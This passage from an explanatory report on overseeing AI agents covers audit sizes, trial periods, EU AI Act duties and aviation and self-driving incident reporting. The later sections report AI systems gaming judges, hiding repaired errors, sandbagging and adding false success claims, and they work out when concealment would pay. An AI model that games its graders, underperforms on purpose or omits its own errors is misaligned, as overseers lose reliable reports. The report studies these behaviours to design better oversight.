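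The limits also determine the minimum size of an audit. To show that the failure rate is below 0.5%, reviewers need to check about 600 actions if they find no failures and about 950 if they find one. For a limit of 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 even if they find no failures. An overseer can refuse a permission on much less evidence, as with the messages.

The overseer should set r to the lower of the estimates from the audit and the recovery tests, and to zero for any type of error that neither covers.

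Missing logs alone can push the worst-case failure rate over the limit. If 2% of the sampled messages have no usable log, all of those messages might have been failures, which would add two percentage points to the failure rate, four times the 0.5% limit. An overseer who wants a strict limit therefore needs nearly complete logs.

### The trial period

A trial exposes users to some risk in return for better evidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that a company can release a self-driving car while its safety is still uncertain if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback after release quickly reduces the uncertainty. B's file changes could meet both conditions, since the estimated failure rate is low and full logs would soon show whether it had risen.

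Suppose the trial covers 2,000 unattended file changes. At B's past rate, about three would fail. The overseer decides beforehand to stop the trial at the eighth failure. If B's failure rate stays the same, the trial has about a 2% chance of ending early through bad luck. If the rate has risen to 0.5%, the trial will end early about 78% of the time, and at 1% it almost certainly will.

B's work reports would be a poor substitute for full logs during the trial. In the earlier example, they included only 4% of B's file repairs. B would normally make about 67 repairs in 2,000 changes, and about three would appear in the reports. If B's repairs doubled, about five would appear, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

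Some events should end the trial immediately, because waiting for a pattern could allow too much harm. These include an attempt to use a tool outside B's permissions and any change to a file that B could not restore. The trial should also stop if logging fails, since the overseer would no longer know whether B was within its limits.

### Withdrawal and re-testing after a change

Evidence can also stop justifying an agent's permissions even if the agent makes no new errors. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid when prices begin to swing wildly, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's authority, for example by lowering its trading limits or requiring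 human approval.

The system also applies a cut in an agent's authority to actions already under way. If the agent had permission to place an order but the order is still in a queue, the system rejects it and requires a new authorisation. Without this check, dozens of approved messages could still go out after B lost the right to send them. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

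A new model version is the most important reason to test again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software. They also calculate how far to trust a development method that has succeeded every time so far. With no other knowledge, the expected chance of success after n successes in n attempts is:

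(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If a supplier's last five updates caused no problems, the estimated chance that the next one will also cause none is 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%. That is too low to let a new version keep the old version's permission to make payments.

But discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to reuse part of it when a self-driving car moves to a new setting, such as from winter to summer driving. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. A thousand clean scenarios from the old setting are then worth about 120 from the new one, and each additional old scenario adds less.

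That exchange rate depends on the example's assumptions, including that the car's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so an overseer has no comparable figure for a new model. It is safer to require approval for consequential actions again until the new version has passed fresh recovery tests and a new audit. Old logs would still show which kinds of error to test first.

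AWS's pattern runs tests whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if the agent makes even one unauthorised tool call during a test attack. Khan and Kumar K S propose replaying the same tasks after a model upgrade and demoting the agent if it leaves more work unverified than before. Both checks are sensible, but an upgraded agent could pass them despite making more errors if it repaired them all. The re-test should therefore measure e and r as well as final results. A scaffold update calls for a new estimate of q even if the model has not changed.

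### The cost of withholding autonomy

A rule based on upper bounds will sometimes deny permissions to an agent that would have used them safely. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how burdensome human approval is and how many failures it prevents.

Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to check an action, staff time costs $40 an hour, each failure costs $100, and reviewers catch half of the failures. The costs for B would be:

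| | 9,000 file changes | 1,000 messages without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on approval | 75 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Cost of approval | $3,000 | $333 |
| Expected failures without approval | 15 | 25 |
| Value of failures that reviewers prevent | $750 | $1,250 |

On these figures, having a reviewer approve file changes costs four times as much as the failures it prevents, while having one approve messages is worthwhile. Unless repairs are costly, B's 300 file repairs don't change that result, because B can make them without a reviewer.

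The result for messages depends heavily on how attentive the reviewers are. If they caught only 13.6% of failures, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval would prevent about $340 of damage and cost $333 in work. The organisation would then be better off improving the review or making the messages safer.

One way to make unattended messages safer is to hold each one for ten minutes before delivery. If B usually notices its mistakes in that time, the eight repairs that relied on recalling a message would still work, and the expected failure rate would return to about 0.5%. B would keep most of the benefit of working unattended without having to make fewer errors.

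Refusing autonomy also limits what the overseer can learn. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until many are on the road. Agents are easier to test because a company can run thousands of copies in a sandbox, but it may not contain the misunderstandings and odd requests of real work. A small trial can show how agents handle these while limiting the damage.

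The overseer may also want to compare B with the employees who would otherwise do the work, but the comparison is unfair if it uses B's full logs and only the errors that employees report. Kalra and Paddock considered the same difference for human drivers, who had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated 382 in total. A company that holds B to the employees' reported error rate could reject it even if it makes fewer errors than they do.

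### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. These duties could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually would not apply to one that edits code or schedules meetings.

The Act does not specifically require a record of errors that the system repaired. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

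Some repaired errors would probably qualify. If a recruitment agent repeatedly rejected applicants because it misread their qualifications, then reversed the decisions, those events would be relevant to identifying a risk. A repaired spelling mistake would not be relevant. In between, the provider has considerable room to decide what is relevant. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Those contents include the start and end of each use, but not errors or repairs.

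*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It also argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair. This is an interpretation of the law, and regulators may not adopt it.

The duty to report serious incidents is narrower. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* defines such an incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to specified kinds of harm, so the duty does not cover an error that the agent repairs before any such harm occurs. Repairing an error after the harm has happened, for example by reversing a wrongful decision, does not by itself remove the duty.

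The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. A run of near misses would be an even earlier warning, but providers don't have to report them, so authorities may not learn of the problem until it causes harm.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty also concerns serious incidents, so it would not normally cover routine self-repairs.

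The logging duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The duty to monitor a system in operation, which is in the same chapter of the Act as the logging duty, was also postponed.

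Article 73 applies earlier, from August 2, 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much it can require before the rules for those systems take effect. A provider could in principle have to report an incident before the Act requires the logs that would explain it. Until the later dates, an organisation that wants a supplier to provide evidence of repaired errors will generally have to ask for it in the contract.

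## Keeping repairs on the record once they count

Once an agent can lose permissions over errors it repaired, its developers and operators have a reason to keep repairs out of the record. A developer might train the agent on scores that fall with each repair it reports. A team might try several prompts and keep the one that produces reports with the fewest repairs, or switch to a scaffold that retries calls silently. Even if nobody intends to deceive, each of these changes lowers the capture rate, so the recorded error rate improves even though the agent makes as many errors as before.

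### What researchers have observed

Some proposals already penalize visible repairs; Amazon's, for example, takes points off for unnecessary retries. There is also evidence that models learn to please whatever judges them, and Yang and colleagues describe two examples from earlier research. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments in which agents work, learned to add assurances of success to the tool results it predicted, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant trained with a method called SALMON appended claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect, and its developers responded with a principle against judging its own performance. Some judges are harder to fool, and in another test, stock persuasive answers that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

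Yang and colleagues infer that training on such judgements may reinforce false reports. One could further infer that agents would learn to omit repairs from their reports if repairs lowered their scores, but none of these experiments penalised an agent for reporting repairs and measured whether it stopped. Edmondson's hospital study suggests that people report fewer errors when they fear blame. A language model has no career to protect, so any similar effect would have to come from its training or from the choices of the people who run it.

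Agents may also stay silent when silence gains them nothing. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when the claim also appeared in memory. In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, attributing the claim to an outside source raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

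The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the new label exposed more errors but did not improve the final answers. The experiment used older models and only 30 problems per combination, and it tested errors in reasoning rather than actions. Still, the result gives overseers a reason not to treat an unreported repair as concealment. It also suggests an easy follow-up experiment. When asking an agent to list its repairs, the scaffold could show it the log as a tool result instead of relying on its memory of the run.

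### When disclosure pays

Suppose an agent loses one point for each repair it discloses. The overseer audits 10% of runs and deducts 20 points for each undisclosed repair it finds. An agent then loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average for each repair it hides, so it loses less by disclosing. A deployed agent doesn't collect points, but the calculation shows which behaviour training would reinforce, or which prompt a team would keep.

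More generally, disclosure pays if:

c < a × m × P

Here c is what the agent loses by disclosing a repair, a is the share of runs audited, m is the chance that an audit of the run finds the repair, and P is the penalty. The example assumes m is 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent no longer gains by disclosing when m falls to 50%, the share of repairs the weaker reviewer found in the audit of agent B.

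| Situation | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds every repair | 2 points | Disclosure |
| The audit finds half of the repairs | 1 point | Neither |
| The audit finds 40% of the repairs | 0.8 points | Silence |
| The repair left no trace in the log | 0 points | Silence |

The penalty also has to apply per hidden repair rather than per run. If the overseer deducts a flat 20 points per run, an agent loses two points on average by hiding three repairs and three points by disclosing them. Agents like B, which repair many errors, would then have the strongest incentive to hide their repairs.

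A small test can mislead a team even when the penalty is well chosen. Suppose the team tries a candid prompt and a silent one on 20 runs each, with one repair per run and a 10% chance that any given run is audited. The candid prompt loses 20 points. The silent prompt loses 40 on average, but there is a 12% chance that none of its runs are audited and it loses nothing, and a 27% chance that the two prompts tie.

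A larger penalty would help when audits are weak. With a penalty of 100 points, an agent would do better to disclose its repairs as long as audits found more than a tenth of them. But the penalty would also fall on agents that did not know they had made a mistake, and Duan and colleagues found many repairs with no sign that the agent had noticed an error. A larger penalty can't make an agent disclose what it hasn't noticed, and it could teach the agent to pad its reports with doubtful repairs.

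An unsure agent has the opposite incentive. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a change it reversed was an error, it expects to lose an average of 0.6 points by staying silent, even under a perfect audit, and one point by disclosing.

Asking the agent to check its work more carefully may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests from real repository histories and found that agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Agents recovered part of their lost performance when told once that something was wrong, but not when given a fresh start without that message. The overseer needs a check other than the agent's own review to catch errors the agent can't recognise.

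The overseer can also reduce what an agent loses by disclosing a repair. If the agent loses nothing, even a small chance of detection makes disclosure worthwhile. The overseer can still count repaired errors when setting permissions by taking the error rate from a random audit of the logs instead of from the agent's disclosures. A repair then affects the estimate equally whether or not the agent discloses it. B would still not get permission to send messages it can't recall, but its disclosures would not be the reason. This works only for repairs that the auditors can find.

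### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI has tested a way to train models to admit misconduct without penalizing them for the admission. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt and then, on request, wrote a second output called a confession. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that cheated to get a higher reward could therefore keep that reward and earn more by admitting what it had done.

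Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be much higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge graded the answers less accurately. But the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

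Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might confess honestly after cheating. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking is then more likely to earn a reward. But when the model writes its confession, it can show how it cheated. If the judge would accept that evidence more than half the time, honesty is the better choice, even though a lie would still work half the time.

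The argument works well for repairs, because an agent can point to the wrong action and the correction in its log. It is weaker when the agent reports that nothing went wrong. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a statement like "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the work itself. The objector expects confessions to help while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, but to help much less with far more capable systems.

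Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. Neither separate rewards nor a larger penalty can solve this problem.

The format would also miss many repairs. In a confession, the model assesses whether its final answer followed the instructions, and after a successful repair the answer usually does. An agent that sent a wrong invite and replaced it could truthfully report full compliance, so the overseer would have to ask about repairs explicitly. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the general weakness that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask but not those they didn't think to ask.

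Their follow-up used a newer training run, and training made the model more likely to state, when it had misbehaved, that it had broken a specific instruction. Confessions appeared to get worse only in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying a model that scored above 50%. A repair record could fail in the same way, by listing what the agent changed without explaining why the original action was wrong.

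*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in a small add-on to the model's weights and switches the add-on off while the model does its main work, so the honesty training cannot alter that work. Confession training, by contrast, changes the same weights that the model uses for its tasks and could, in theory, make it worse at them. There are no published results for either method on how often agents report repaired actions.

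### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots. After a crash killed 92 people in Virginia in December 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots and others to report safety incidents. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that this first programme failed because the FAA could punish the people it was asking for information, and because many in aviation believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions.

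In 1976 NASA took over collecting and analysing reports. NASA removed the names, and the FAA promised not to discipline people for most of the violations they reported. The FAA, aviation groups and the system's managers judged the promise "an absolutely critical incentive". The history doesn't show how much the promise contributed by itself, because the system also relied on anonymity, NASA's independence and the backing of pilots' organisations.

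The protection was controversial. In 1979 the head of the FAA proposed ending what he called blanket immunity because he thought it interfered with enforcement, and he modified the plan after strong opposition. The current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), waive fines and licence suspensions under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
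- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still find a violation, and it can act on evidence from other sources. An overseer could treat agents similarly. Prompt disclosure would remove the extra penalty for a repaired error, but the error would still count in the audited rate, and disclosure would not excuse an attempt to use a forbidden tool. The reports should go to someone whose results don't depend on the agent looking good. NASA follows this principle by barring its analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

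Anonymity transfers less well to AI agents, because the overseer needs to know which agent and model version made the error. NASA's system helps find hazards, but because pilots choose whether to report, the number of reports can't be used to estimate how common incidents are. An agent's voluntary disclosures would have the same limitation.

### How California's self-driving reports changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tried to measure something closer to a rate. From 2014, it required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged". A car disengaged when its self-driving mode switched off because the technology failed or because a person had to take over for safety.

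According to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, each company developed its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* gives examples. Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported 105 disengagements in 131,671 miles, but only from what it called "planned tests".

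Those figures work out to one disengagement every 1,254 miles, but that rate can't fairly be compared with another company's because the companies used different definitions. Claims Journal (2020) quoted Waymo's statement that the measure gave no relevant insight into the capabilities of Waymo's technology, and Cruise's founder called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most purposes. These companies had an interest in discrediting an unflattering number, but the California DMV also warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. None of this proves that anyone deliberately hid disengagements.

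New California regulations, approved on April 28, 2026, replace disengagement reports with monthly reports on specific events. The reporting duties begin 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be August 26 if they took effect on approval. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports mixed safety problems with routine and precautionary interventions. Under the new rules, companies report a system failure only when a test driver takes over in response, so they don't report a malfunction as a system failure if the car recovers by itself.

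Two parts of the California DMV's new rules would be useful for agents. Companies must report every system failure that meets the definition, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They must also report months with no events. A similar report for an agent would distinguish a run without repairs from one whose log is missing.

The rules also set a measurable threshold for hard braking. During testing, a company must report any braking that cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second while slowing it at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The record could therefore include a car that corrects its own error by stopping just in time for an obstacle it noticed late, as well as a car that brakes correctly for a reckless driver. The threshold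 leaves little room for a company's judgement about what to report, but someone still has to work out which events were errors.

### The smallest useful record of a repair

An overseer could apply the same approach to agents by having the scaffold flag possible repairs. For example, it could flag any run in which an agent changes the same booking twice, cancels a payment it has just made or repeats a failed call. Some flags will be false alarms, such as when a customer changes their mind. For each real repair, the record needs at least six fields, because a bare mention tells the reader too little. Here is how they might look for a refund sent to the wrong customer:

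| Field | Example | Can the scaffold write it without the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Refund | Yes, from the tool call |
| How the error was noticed | The agent looked up the order after paying | Partly |
| Time to repair | 40 seconds | Yes, once it has matched the error to the correction |
| Side effects | The wrong customer received an email | Partly, from the records of connected systems |
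| Reversibility | Reversible until the bank settles the payment | Yes, from a list the overseer prepares |
| Model version | Versions of the model and the scaffold | Yes |

For the second field, the scaffold can record whether an error message, a test, a blocked action or a person's objection came just before the correction. If the agent noticed its mistake during reasoning that nobody stored, only the agent can explain what prompted the correction, and the record should label that explanation as the agent's own account. Side effects are even harder to record, because the scaffold may detect that an email went out but not that the customer spent the money.

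The time to repair should include both the delay before the agent noticed the error and the time it took to fix it. A long delay before noticing suggests that the agent needs better checks, while a long repair after that suggests that the fix is difficult. When the scaffold repairs a failed call without involving the model, the scaffold has to write the whole record, including the first attempt, because the model never saw the failure.

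AWS's pattern shows that much of this is practical. For every tool call, it stores the chosen tool, the input, the policy that applied, the result and the system's state before the call. A gateway outside the agent's process routes the calls. An overseer could compare the earlier state with the final one to check whether a repair restored everything. The pattern also stores the agent's reasoning, which is useful, but training could distort it more easily than the rest of the record.

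### Immediate notices and periodic summaries

At two minutes each, notices for all 380 of agent B's repairs would take its overseer nearly 13 hours to read. Most of them would describe problems that no longer existed. People who approve routine prompts by reflex would probably dismiss routine notices the same way, including the few that mattered.

Summaries save the overseer time but can arrive too late. If B sends private data to the wrong customer and recalls the message a minute later, the customer may already have read it, and the company may need to act that day. The overseer should therefore get an immediate notice when a repair leaves a side effect that someone can still limit, when it involves an especially dangerous kind of action, or when the scaffold can't confirm that the repair worked. If 20 of B's repairs met any of these conditions, the notices would take about 40 minutes to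 read. A monthly summary could cover the other 360 repairs, with counts by action type and cause.

Aviation and California both handle urgent reports faster than routine ones. NASA removes the names from time-critical reports and passes them on promptly, while broader findings go into periodic publications. Eisenbraun describes a 1979 alert that led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet. In California, autonomous vehicle companies summarise system failures monthly but have 72 hours to hand over a police notice of an alleged traffic violation. The limit falls to 24 hours if the officer marks the notice as a priority because the car appeared dangerous, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

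Some errors are harmless individually but serious in large numbers. If one misread setting led B to send 300 wrong messages and recall each one, each message might be too minor to justify a notice, and the monthly summary could come weeks after the first message. The scaffold should also alert the overseer when repairs with the same apparent cause pass a set number, such as five in a day. It can count repairs by tool and type of correction without asking the agent. A single notice could cover the whole group.
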